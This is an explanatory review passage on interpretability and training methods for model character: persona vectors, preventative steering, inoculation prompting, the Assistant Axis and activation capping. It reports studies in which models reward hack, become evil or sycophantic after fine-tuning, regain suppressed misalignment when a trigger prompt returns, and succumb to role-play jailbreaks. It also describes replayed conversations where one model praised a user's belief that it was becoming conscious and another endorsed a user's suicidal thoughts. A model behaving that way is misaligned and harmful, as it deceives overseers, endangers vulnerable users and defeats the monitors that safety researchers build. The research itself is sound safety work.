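Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used Anthropic's method to extract vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination from Llama. They compared these with the features of a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but learns one dictionary for two models. The cosine similarity between each vector and its closest feature was 0.38 for sycophancy, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for hallucination. Squaring the similarity gives the share of the vector's squared length that lies along the feature,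 so the best single feature accounts for only about 14% of the vector for sycophancy, 12% for evil and 7% for hallucination.

A group of features can do much better. Jiralerspong and Bricken took the shared features closest to Llama's sycophancy vector and averaged their counterparts in Qwen, giving more weight to the closer matches. Adding this weighted average to Qwen made it flatter the user much as Llama had with the original vector. The mixture of features evidently captured enough of the vector to reproduce its effect in another company's model.

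An insulting reply and a manipulative one can have the same projection on the evil vector, so a developer who cares much more about manipulation than about insults would do better to monitor manipulation separately.

### Reading the trait before the reply

To test monitoring, the researchers wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and combined them with various questions. They measured the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and projected it onto the persona vector. Higher projections tended to be followed by answers that showed the trait more strongly, for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The Fellows who studied misaligned features chose the same position because they had found that it contains a lot of information about the upcoming reply.

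If evil answers came only after high projections, a developer could set a threshold and, when the projection passed it, stop the reply before the user saw any of it. Measuring the projection adds almost no computation to running the model.

Anthropic hoped that such readings would also detect shifts caused by jailbreaks, gradual drift during a conversation, or training. It suggested that users might want to see the readings too, since a highly active sycophancy vector could mean the model isn't giving a straight answer.

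Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, built a tool of this kind for people who design their own chatbots. They used the smaller model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and took the reading at the end of the system prompt, before any user message. To test the tool, they had Claude 3.5 Haiku write five prompts expressing each trait at each level from 1 to 5. R², the share of the variation in the readings that a straight line through the levels accounts for, was between 0.73 and 0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, humour and toxicity, but only about 0.56 for sycophancy and 0.34 for hallucination. Karny and colleagues suggest that hallucination is harder to elicit consistently, so the answers used to build its vector are less representative.

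Some of the variation was unrelated to character. Shorter prompts gave more extreme readings even when the meaning was the same, and readings were stable only for complete, properly punctuated sentences. An alarm with a fixed threshold could therefore go off because someone had shortened a prompt. Readings for different traits were also on different scales, so Karny and colleagues had to rescale each one using prompts that pushed the trait to its extremes.

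They then asked 80 people to design a chatbot for emotional support and predict its traits. The predictions differed significantly from the readings on eleven of the fifteen traits they could analyse. Karny and colleagues concluded that people misjudge how their chatbots will behave. However, their R² test had compared the readings with the level Haiku was asked for, not with what the chatbot wrote, so errors in the readings could explain some of the disagreement. People who saw the readings trusted their chatbots more but revised their prompts no more often, which is worrying for a safety tool unless the readings are accurate.

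Anthropic's own experiment is stronger because it compared the readings with the model's actual answers. Even so, the correlation could come largely from differences between the system prompts. Suppose every answer under an evil prompt scores about 90 with a projection near 8, and every answer under a helpful prompt scores about 0 with a projection near 3. The correlation across all the answers would be almost perfect, but the projection might still be useless for predicting which questions will draw bad answers under the same prompt. A developer whose system prompt is fixed needs that prediction.

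The experiment was also an easy test of detection, because the system prompts openly encouraged or discouraged the trait, and anyone who read them could have made much the same prediction. A hidden trait would be harder to detect, for example in a model that behaves well until it sees a particular phrase, or one that manipulates people while sounding kind. The method finds its direction from answers that a judge recognises as evil, so a well-disguised answer would get a low score and be excluded from the evil set. Disguised malice might still lie along the same direction, but tests with open instructions can't establish that. OpenAI's latent 10 did give an early warning of misbehaviour, but the models in that experiment hadn't been trained to conceal anything.

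## August 2025 onwards: using persona vectors during fine-tuning

In its August 2025 announcement, Anthropic also proposed using persona vectors to control what a model learns from fine-tuning. Research on emergent misalignment had shown that training a model on a narrow fault could change its behaviour broadly. Anthropic's researchers therefore built datasets that would give a model bad traits, and looked for ways to train on them without the model acquiring those traits.

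One of these datasets, Mistake GSM8K II, contains school mathematics questions with wrong answers. According to Anthropic, models trained on it became evil and sycophantic and made things up, which surprised the researchers. Other data from the project show a trait openly. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks how to help someone become more open to other perspectives, and the assistant recommends gaslighting the person and cutting them off from other views.

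An ordinary filter could find and delete that answer. A wrong sum is much less obviously a threat to a model's character, and flawed data may also teach the model something the developer wants it to learn.

### Steering after training or during it

Anthropic first fine-tuned the models as usual, then subtracted the trait's vector from the activations whenever the models generated text. This reversed the change in character but lowered their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test. The alternative, preventative steering, adds the vector for the bad trait during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards. Models trained this way largely kept their good behaviour, with little or no loss on MMLU.

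Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, compared the two remedies on a more ordinary task, teaching a model new facts. They expected this training to also make the model more likely to make things up, because a network processes a true statement that is new to it much like an invented one.

Chen and Arditi fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each written as 20 different questions and answers. The model's accuracy on reworded questions rose from 6% to 93%. They then adjusted each remedy until the model hallucinated no more than it had before fine-tuning. Subtracting the hallucination vector after training reduced accuracy on the new facts to 37%, while adding it during training left accuracy at 79%.

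Preventative steering was clearly better here, and it left MMLU scores intact. But accuracy on the new facts fell from 93% to 79%, so the model lost about one in seven of the answers it would otherwise have got right. MMLU scores don't reflect this loss because MMLU doesn't test the new facts. The loss is larger than Chen and Arditi suggest when they call the side effects minor.

### Why adding a trait can stop a model from learning it

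Consider a single direction, v, and suppose that a model would fit the training answers best if its activations moved 3 units along it. Call the shift that the data require *d*, the shift that the researchers supply *s*, and the shift that training builds into the weights *w*. A simple measure of the remaining error is

$$L(w)=\tfrac{1}{2}(w+s-d)^2$$

Training changes *w* until this error is as small as possible, which happens at

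$$w=d-s$$

Without steering, *s* is 0, so the weights learn the whole shift of 3 and the model keeps the trait. If the researchers set *s* to 3, the error is already zero and the weights learn no shift along *v*. When they stop adding the vector, the activations return to where they were before fine-tuning.

With a dose of 1, the weights would still have to learn the remaining shift of 2. A dose of 5 is more than the data require, so the weights would learn a shift of −2 to compensate. After the researchers remove the vector, the model trained with a dose of 5 would have less of the trait than it started with.

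Anthropic compares preventative steering to a vaccine. A vaccine works by provoking a response, so the comparison fits an overdose better than an exact dose, at which the weights don't change along v at all.

Overdoses seem to occur in practice. Chen and Arditi also applied preventative steering while training on correct medical answers and on answers the model had written itself. These data require little or no shift towards a bad trait, so the formula predicts a negative *w*. Sycophancy and hallucination fell below their original levels, to about zero, and MMLU scores hardly changed. Grant and colleagues trained on openly evil answers and then measured activations directly. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's projection on the evil vector by 5.7, whereas preventative steering left it 7.0 lower than in the original model, even with the steering vector removed.

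The toy example adds a single amount of a single direction, but a real network can learn a trait in many more ways. If the data also require a shift of 2 at right angles to v, adding v does not supply that shift, which may carry part of the trait.

The required shift can also vary between examples. Suppose half require a shift of 6 and the other half none. A constant dose of 3 matches the average but is wrong for every example. If the network can tell the two halves apart, it can still learn to behave badly on prompts like those in the first half.

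Grant and colleagues tested the idea that the vector leaves the weights less to learn. If this were the whole explanation, adding the vector should reduce the model's error on evil training answers, and protection should be complete at the strength where the error is lowest. The error was lowest at a strength of 0.75, but a model fine-tuned at a strength of 1 still scored 63.3 out of 100 for evil, compared with 91.7 without steering. The score fell to 33.3 at a strength of 2 and 2.8 at a strength of 9. At a strength of 2, the error was already higher than with no vector, so much of the protection came from strengths above the one that best fit the training data.

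Grant and colleagues also altered the training signal, without adding any vector to the activations. Training calculates which way each activation should move to reduce the error. At every layer, they removed the part of this signal that lay along the evil vector. The model still scored 89.6, almost the same as the 90.0 it reached normally, although the toy example suggests that it should have learned little of the trait. When they instead forced this part of the signal to point away from evil, the score was 0.5.

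A model can evidently learn to be evil without a direct push along the evil vector, and pushing against the trait protects the model far better than only removing the push towards it. The researchers kept these runs short because forcing the signal for longer made the models incoherent. Preventative steering still worked to some extent after they removed the signal along the vector, so pushing against the trait is only part of the explanation.

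Large doses of the vector can also block harmless learning. Grant and colleagues rewrote the evil answers in capital letters, a habit the model should still be able to learn. Without the vector, 99.4% of the trained model's text was in capitals. At a strength of 2, this fell to 50.8%, and strengths of 3 or more blocked the habit along with almost all of the evil. As in Nadaf's experiment, some of the protection may come from blocking learning in general, so tests need to include something the model is supposed to learn.

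### Estimating the shift before training

A developer can estimate *d* before training begins. Anthropic calls its estimate of how much a training sample would strengthen a trait the projection difference. As *Toward Steering LLM Personality* describes the calculation, the researchers took a prompt *x* from the dataset and had the original model write its own answer, *y′*. They recorded the activations at one layer for this answer and for the dataset's answer, *y*, subtracted one from the other, and compared the result with the persona vector. Written as a projection, this is

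$$\Delta P=\frac{\big(a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big)\cdot v}{\|v\|}$$

where *a* is the activation for an answer to the prompt.

The model's own answer provides a baseline. Almost any reply to a request for a villain's speech might project strongly on the evil vector. If the dataset's speech projects to 7 and the model's own to 6.5, the difference is only 0.5, so training on the dataset's speech should change the model little. A cruel answer to a question about pets might project to only 4, but if the model's own answer projects to 1, the difference is 3.

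Across eight fine-tuning datasets, projection differences were good predictors of which traits each dataset would induce. A developer can use them to spot problems before any training, whereas OpenAI's toxic persona latent had given early warning of misalignment in models that were already fine-tuned. Calculating projection differences takes extra computation because the original model has to answer every prompt in the dataset.

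Anthropic then tried the method on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. The researchers trained separate models on samples with high projection differences, samples with low ones, and random samples. Models trained on the high-difference samples showed more of the trait than those trained on random samples, and models trained on the low-difference samples typically showed less.

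This pattern remained after a language model filtered out samples that openly showed the trait. Some of the samples the filter missed involved requests for romantic or sexual roleplay, which activated the sycophancy vector. Others contained answers to vague questions, which promoted hallucination. Such an answer may contain nothing false, but it can teach a model to guess what the user meant when it should ask.

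The researchers trained models on the samples and measured the models' behavior, which gives stronger evidence than a correlation between projections and a judge's opinion of the data. The results show that projection differences can sort a large dataset into more and less risky parts. They are weaker evidence that projection differences can predict the effect of one conversation, because the experiment compared groups chosen from the two extremes.

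### Requesting the bad behaviour in the prompt

In October 2025, two groups published inoculation prompting, a method that needs no vectors. Developers add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then remove the request when they use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the base model Qwen-2-7B on programming solutions that all cheated by working only for the test case in the prompt. When they added an instruction to write such code to the training prompts, the trained model cheated less and solved more problems correctly. With two of the four instructions they tried, it did better than before training. They think the model learned to follow instructions and write valid code without learning to cheat.

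The method also reduced toxicity in replies to Reddit posts, sycophancy about mathematics, and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Instructions that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training generally protected better against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. The exception was the Qwen base model, which did not follow the instructions to cheat when tested before training, but still benefited from training with them.

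The wording of an inoculation prompt can matter a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected against sycophancy much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". In two of six models, inoculation also made the model more likely to misbehave when asked to.

In another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) showed that the method can separate traits that always occur together in the training data. They trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters, with an instruction that the model always speaks Spanish. When the instruction was removed after training, the model replied in English but still often used capitals.

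They then used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while fine-tuning on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. The instruction greatly reduced misalignment in every case, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data. One dataset contained only harmless but unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

Tan and colleagues suggest that a model fine-tuned on such data normally infers malicious intent and moves away from its default assistant persona. In their view, an instruction that already describes the assistant as malicious accounts for the answers, so training changes the default persona less. They think this also explains why insecure code caused so little misalignment when the user wanted it for a security course. The results fit this account, but they also fit a simpler one that doesn't involve a persona, where the instruction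 makes the answers easier to predict and so leaves less for training to change.

Anthropic says on its Alignment Science blog that preventative steering can be viewed as a variant of inoculation prompting. The two methods gave similar protection in Grant and colleagues' main experiment, where prompts reduced the evil score from 91.7 to 31.6 and the vector reduced it to 33.3. But the prompts lowered the model's error on the evil answers, as the "less to learn" explanation predicts, whereas the vector raised it at the strength that produced the 33.3 score.

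Preventative steering and prompts also had very different effects on models that were already evil. When Grant and colleagues trained such a model on more evil data, preventative steering lowered its final score by 61.0 points compared with training without protection, while prompts lowered it by only 0.7. They had chosen each prompt at random from a set of three. A single fixed prompt worked better, but it still removed much less of an existing trait than the vector did.

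Inoculation prompting can also leave a trait that a trigger brings back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes fine-tuning that led models to identify as Hitler. When fine-tuning used one inoculation prompt, none did so without a system prompt, but restoring the inoculation prompt brought the behaviour back in 90% of cases. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that prompts are better at bringing back a suppressed behaviour if they put the model in an internal state similar to its state during inoculated training. This similarity predicted the effect better than similarity in wording or meaning did.

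Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *Inoculation Adapters* that even telling an inoculated model that it was *not* a malicious, evil assistant could trigger misalignment. A developer who tests an inoculated model only with its usual prompt could easily miss this.

Despite these problems, inoculation prompting has been used on commercial models. It requires only a change to the training text, so Tan and colleagues could use it on GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, without access to the model's activations. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic has reported using the method to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Riché and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) by 75–90% in production reinforcement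 learning. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* reports that the method only partially protects against the reward hacking itself.

### Later tests of preventative steering

Results for preventative steering vary greatly between traits. Grant and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to talk like a pirate, and the vector reduced its score for pirate speech from 95.2 to 2.5. At the same strength, the hallucination vector reduced Qwen3-4B's hallucination score only from 99.2 to 98.5, while inoculation prompts reduced it to 56.3. In Qwen2.5-7B, the hallucination score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0.

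Chen and Arditi had brought hallucination back to its original level in the same Qwen2.5 model. They added the vector at every layer, whereas Grant and colleagues added it at one, which may explain the difference. The training data also differed, and learning true facts may require a much smaller shift towards hallucination than learning from answers full of made-up claims.

A vector for one trait can also protect against another. Grant and colleagues found that the evil vector reduced learned sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2, but the sycophancy vector reduced learned evil only from 91.7 to 81.4. They had predicted this asymmetry by measuring how each vector changed the training signal in the original model. The measurement takes so little compute that developers can make it before fine-tuning, though it wrongly indicated that the hallucination vector would work well in Qwen2.5-7B.

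In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the method affects how often a model refuses harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers while adding the matching vector at one layer. Models trained without steering showed the trait at levels of 89% to 100%. The table shows the trait's level at the strongest steering, and the share of harmful requests in the HarmBench test that succeeded with no steering and with the strongest steering.

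| Model | Trait | Trait, strongest steering | Harmful requests that succeeded, no steering | Harmful requests that succeeded, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
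| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |

The hallucination vector changed refusal much more than it changed hallucination. This may be because a model that makes things up answers questions when it should decline, so the vector could include a general willingness to answer. Training on hallucinated answers had apparently weakened refusal, and Tang and colleagues think steering may mostly have counteracted this.

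For sycophancy, steering the larger Qwen model left the HarmBench result unchanged, but compliance with unsafe requests in another safety test, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%. None of these changes showed up in MMLU scores, which varied by at most 2.1 points as Tang and colleagues increased the steering strength for a given model and trait. They ran each setting only once, so the small differences for sycophancy could be noise. The large falls for hallucination are less likely to be noise because they appeared in all three models.

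Riché and colleagues made the broadest comparison, across nine training tasks and five model families. Each task combined a trait the model should learn with one it should not. In one task, the training data gave dangerous advice in French about extreme sports, and the model was meant to learn to speak French without becoming misaligned.

Of the four existing methods the researchers tested, preventative steering and inoculation prompting offered the best compromises between suppressing bad traits and keeping good ones. Both did worse on average than the researchers' own method, though the uncertainty was too large to establish by how much. In the new method, the developer first trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to produce the bad trait, then attaches it while training the model on the main task and discards it afterwards. The basic version suppressed bad traits more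 strongly than preventative steering but preserved good traits less well.

Three of the tasks involved traits that a prompt could not bring out. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods on these tasks. Preventative steering kept one model from learning to write in a cipher and another from learning to produce hate speech, which that model had refused to write when prompted. It did not keep a base model from learning sycophancy.

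## January 2026: the Assistant Axis and drift away from the Assistant

A model's character can also change during a single conversation, without any fine-tuning. A persona vector detects such a change only if someone has already chosen the right trait to measure. In January 2026, Lu and colleagues in the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programmes looked for a more general measure of how far a model had moved from its usual Assistant character towards any other. They named the direction they found the Assistant Axis and called the movement persona drift.

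### A map of 275 roles

Lu and colleagues studied three open chat models, Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, including editors, gamers, ghosts, oracles and hive minds. They wrote five system prompts for each role and asked the same 240 questions under each prompt, which produced the 1,200 responses per role mentioned earlier. One question was how the model views people who take credit for others' work.

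A judge model sorted the responses by whether the responding model had taken on the role fully, partly (while still calling itself an AI) or not at all. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations for full and partial role-play separately, so a role such as "robot" could produce two vectors. They required at least ten responses for each vector and got 377 to 463 vectors per model. They call the space spanned by these vectors "persona space".

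To describe its shape, they used principal component analysis. This method subtracts the average vector from every role vector *r*, then finds the direction *u*, of length one, along which the results are most spread out:

$$u_1=\arg\max_{\|u\|=1}\sum_i \langle r_i-\bar r,\,u\rangle^2$$

The second component is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Suppose that, after we subtract the average, four roles lie at (6, 8), (−6, −8), (−4, 3) and (4, −3). The first two are each 10 units from the centre along the line through (0.6, 0.8), and the other two are each 5 units from the centre along the perpendicular line. The squared distances add up to 200 for the first line and 50 for the second, so the first component accounts for 80% of the variation.

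The table shows how many components each real model needed to reach 70% and lists some of the roles at each end of the first component.

| Model | Components for 70% of the variation | One end of the first component | Other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 4 | bohemian, trickster, bard | engineer, analyst, researcher |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8 | bohemian, wanderer, trickster | evaluator, examiner, reviewer |
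| Llama 3.3 70B | 19 | ghost, hermit, wraith | interpreter, tutor, evaluator |

These are small numbers for activations with thousands of dimensions. Averaging is probably part of the reason, since it removes most of what distinguishes one answer from another. When Lu and colleagues looked at 18,777 replies to prompts from a dataset of real chats, the components of persona space accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations. They think the rest reflects the content and syntax of the replies.

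The first component was very similar in all three models, with the roles' positions on it correlating above 0.92 for every pair. The second component was similar in Qwen and Llama (0.89) but different in Gemma. In Qwen and Llama, it ran from swarms and hives to teenagers and procrastinators. The third components had less in common.

Lu and colleagues then located the default Assistant on this map, using the model's answers to the same 240 questions with either no system prompt or one telling it to respond as itself. On a scale where the most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the Assistant was 0.03 from one end of the first component, but at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine.

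The results of principal component analysis depend on which roles are included. A list with roles as different as consultant and leviathan is likely to vary most between sober and fantastical roles, and a list of professions might have had a different first component. However, Lu and colleagues got a similar result from their vectors for 240 traits, whose first component ran from traits such as calm and conscientious to traits such as flippant and bitter.

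### The axis and its effect on behaviour

The Assistant Axis is another difference of means. Lu and colleagues averaged the vectors for fully played roles and subtracted the result from the average activation of the default Assistant:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{Assistant}}-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}r_i$$

The same subtraction would give an axis for any character, such as a pirate. The Assistant's axis is notable because it roughly matches the first principal component, which is the main way in which the roles differ. The cosine similarity between the two was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Since 0.71 squared is about a half, up to about half of the axis's squared length could lie outside that component.

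The match may not hold in every model. In Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier release, the default Assistant was not at one end of the first component. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend calculating the axis by subtraction. They called the axis the leading component of persona space in their original abstract, but call it simply an axis in activation space in the abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML.

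To test whether the axis affects behaviour, the researchers added it to the activations at a middle layer. They chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked questions such as "What is your name?" When Qwen was told that it was a debugger, it normally gave its name as Qwen. When it was steered away from the Assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. When it was steered further, it called itself C-17 and said that it prayed to the god of the code.

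Qwen tended to invent human lives for itself, Gemma more often adopted nonhuman identities, and Llama was evenly split between the two. With strong steering, both Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, theatrical prose. Anthropic suggested in its announcement that models may share some behaviour at the extreme of "average role-playing". The roles in that average include many ghosts, oracles and other fantastical beings, so the mystical style is not very surprising.

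Steering towards the Assistant made the models harder to jailbreak. Lu and colleagues took 1,100 prompts from a dataset in which the model is told to play someone likely to help with a harmful request. Without steering, the prompts succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the harmful questions alone. Steering reduced the success rate significantly, mostly without making the models refuse more often. In one example, Llama was told to play an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt businesses that damage the environment. It suggested vandalism without steering, but boycotts and reports to regulators when steered.

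Some steered answers were harmless mainly because they were vague. Before steering, Llama, playing a scientist who ignores contrary evidence, explained how to cherry-pick participants and manipulate the data. After steering, its answer still aimed to prove the hypothesis but gave only generic steps. The judge scored answers by whether a person could use them to do harm, so a model that became less specific would also have scored as safer.

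### Evidence from base models

Lu and colleagues investigated whether post-training creates the axis or base models already have it. They fed the chat version's answers in each role to the base version of Gemma and recorded its activations. The base model's first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the chat model's, and the Assistant's answers again lay at one end of the first component.

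A base model, which has never been trained as an assistant, can therefore distinguish the Assistant's writing from a bard's in much the same way as a chat model does. However, both models were reading the same text, which a chat model had written. Their similar activations show that the base model can represent these differences, but don't show how readily it would produce such a character itself.

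In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues added the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B to the base versions as these completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". They collected 400 completions for each opening at each steering strength. When the models were steered towards the Assistant, the speakers in the completions were more often therapists, consultants and other people in supportive professions, and less often people with a religious purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful.

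Llama's speakers became less likely to call themselves creative or curious, and Gemma's less likely to call themselves outgoing or anxious. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant mainly inherits from helpful human characters in the pre-training text and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, during post-training. The steering results are better evidence for this than the similarity of the components, because the axis changed what the base models wrote in a direction that makes sense for an assistant. The conclusion also fits the earlier finding that steering vectors from base Llama 2 work in its chat version.

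### What moves a model along the axis

To study drift, Lu and colleagues had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems and the philosophy of AI. Each simulated user had a background and a subject to discuss. One was a graduate student who felt paralysed by minor criticism from an adviser. Each model being tested had 100 conversations in each field with each of the three models that played the user.

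The models stayed close to the Assistant in coding conversations and mostly did so in writing conversations, although Gemma drifted somewhat when users wanted a particular creative voice. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, all three moved towards the other end of the axis. Llama moved furthest when discussing whether AI has subjective experience.

Anthropic presented these results under the heading "Persona drift happens naturally". That is too strong for this experiment, because Lu and colleagues told the simulated users that their purpose was to evoke "interesting persona behavior". They also told the users to write like people seeking help, and checked that the conversations seemed natural. The instructions were the same for all four fields, so the comparison between fields is more reliable than any estimate of how often real conversations drift.

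A low projection might also reflect the subject of a conversation rather than a change of character. Differences in subject cancelled out when Lu and colleagues built the axis, but they do not cancel in a comparison between a conversation about grief and one about software. The same Assistant would use a different tone and vocabulary to reply kindly to an upset person than to explain code.

Lu and colleagues converted the user's latest message into a vector representing its meaning and used that vector to predict the next reply's projection. The predictions accounted for between 53% and 77% of the variation in the projection (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but for only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. For example, a request for a checklist might bring the projection to 8 whether the previous reply was at 2 or at 7. The request would then predict the projection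 well but not the change, which could be 6 or 1.

These results suggest that the model responds mostly to what the user has just written. The term "drift" can therefore mislead by implying that a model slides away gradually and carries its new character forward. A conversation may still deteriorate over time, because each reply influences what the user writes next.

Models stayed near the Assistant when users asked for bounded tasks, technical explanations, edits or practical advice. They moved away when users pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, demanded to know what its experience was like, asked for a specific authorial voice, or disclosed emotional distress. In one conversation, Lu and colleagues used a jailbreak to make Qwen play a broker in illegal trading information. Qwen's projection onto the Assistant Axis fell at once and fell again when the user asked about the broker's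 background, but rose when the user asked for explanations. After enough requests for explanations, Qwen refused half the time when asked how to get a fake passport, though it had answered the earlier unethical questions every time.

The stability of coding conversations may not hold in much longer sessions. The benchmark *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations on agentic coding, in which a model uses tools to carry out many steps of a software project. Some drifted substantially, mainly in how they described their identity and in their writing style. Summarising the earlier part of a session to save space did not reliably reset them. However, the models were continuing transcripts produced by other models, so the benchmark does not establish how far each would drift in its own session.

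### Distance from the Assistant and harmful answers

A model may move away from the Assistant and remain harmless. To see how often harm followed, Lu and colleagues opened each conversation by assigning the model one of the 275 roles and asking an unrelated question. They recorded the reply's projection onto the Assistant Axis, then asked a harmful question, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. They paired each of 2,750 openings with 440 harmful questions, for about 1.2 million combinations.

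The correlation between the first reply's distance from the Assistant and the rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate. Models very rarely gave harmful answers when the first reply was near the Assistant end, but further away the rate depended heavily on the role. For example, the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

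The axis therefore measures departure from the usual character better than it measures danger. A developer could use it to find conversations worth checking, but would need another measure, perhaps a persona vector for malice, to tell a harmless character such as an angel from a harmful one such as a demon. A high reading is more useful by itself, at least for harm that starts with the model taking on another role. These tests did not include models whose Assistant had itself become malicious through fine-tuning.

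### Activation capping

Adding the axis to every activation would push a model towards the Assistant even when it was already there. Lu and colleagues instead set a minimum, τ, for the projection and intervened only below it:

$$h\leftarrow h-v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0)$$

Here v has length one. Suppose τ is 5. If an activation has a projection of 2, then 2 − 5 = −3, so the formula adds 3v and the projection rises to 5. If the projection is 7, then 7 − 5 = 2 and the minimum of 2 and 0 is 0, so the activation stays the same. Ordinary steering with 3v would have raised the second projection to 10.

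With v = (0.6, 0.8), for example, the activation (2, 1) has a projection of 2 onto v and becomes (3.8, 3.4). The part at right angles to v stays the same. The method is called activation capping, although in this use it sets a minimum for the projection.

Lu and colleagues chose the threshold using 912,000 responses, including default answers and role-play. The best setting was what they call the 25th percentile, which was close to the average for ordinary Assistant responses. They seem to count percentiles from the Assistant end, because they describe the 1st as a stricter cap than the 25th. If ordinary responses are spread evenly around their average, this cap would also alter about half of them, though many of the changes would be small. That would make capping less selective than Anthropic implied when it announced that capping leaves most behaviour untouched.

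Capping one layer had little useful effect. The best results came from capping layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. In these two models, the rate of harmful answers to the 1,100 jailbreaks fell by nearly 60% (roughly 50% according to the announcement). Overall performance on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall, and some settings slightly improved the scores.

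Even so, cutting the original success rates by 60% would leave at least a quarter of the jailbreaks working. Lu and colleagues also chose the best settings using these same tests, so the method may work somewhat less well on new prompts. Capping along the first component reduced harmful answers less than capping along the Assistant Axis.

Lu and colleagues then tested capping on simulated conversations with vulnerable users. In one conversation without capping, the user came to believe that Qwen was becoming conscious and said family members were worried. Qwen was cautious at first, but later called the user a pioneer of a new kind of mind. In another, a distressed user became attached to Llama, which encouraged the user's isolation and then endorsed suicidal thoughts. When both conversations were replayed with capping, Qwen stayed measured about consciousness, and Llama recognised the user's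 distress and suggested contacting other people.

The replays reused the original user messages, although a real user would probably have responded differently to the better answers. Keeping the messages constant is a good way to compare individual replies, but it cannot show how a conversation with a capped model would develop. A few selected conversations are also not enough to estimate how often capping would help a vulnerable person or make an already good reply worse.

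Capping needs access to a model's activations while it runs, which the developer of a commercial model has. Anthropic and the interpretability platform Neuronpedia released a demonstration that lets people chat with a standard and a capped model and see each model's readings. Lu and colleagues call using such interventions in production an open challenge, and suggest preventative steering during training as an alternative.

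### Other models and other languages

None of the three models was a frontier model or used a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token. None reasoned at length before answering (Lu and colleagues turned off Qwen's thinking mode). A model that reasons for thousands of tokens has more opportunity to drift from the Assistant or return to it, and these experiments can't show which is more likely.

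Lu and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a single linear direction is probably flawed, because some aspects of the Assistant may be represented nonlinearly or may never appear explicitly in the activations. The axis also varies with the language of the conversation. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted it from Qwen 3 32B separately in 31 languages, using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. Their English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, so the smaller sample was adequate. The other languages' axes had an average similarity of 0.743 with the English axis, ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish.

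Two separate extractions in Swahili had a similarity of 0.886 to each other, so random variation explains only a small part of the difference from English. Languages with more pages in Common Crawl, a large web archive, generally had axes closer to the English one. Chinese was an exception, with a similarity of only 0.621. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese Assistant may be defined partly by following rules, since Qwen models avoid politically sensitive subjects in Chinese.

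The capping threshold transferred to other languages less well than the axis itself. The default Assistant was above the English threshold in English but below it in all 30 other languages. An English cap would therefore alter the model's normal state in those languages, most of all in the ones with the least text online. Yoo and colleagues compared positions on the axis without running the cap, so its effect on replies is unknown.

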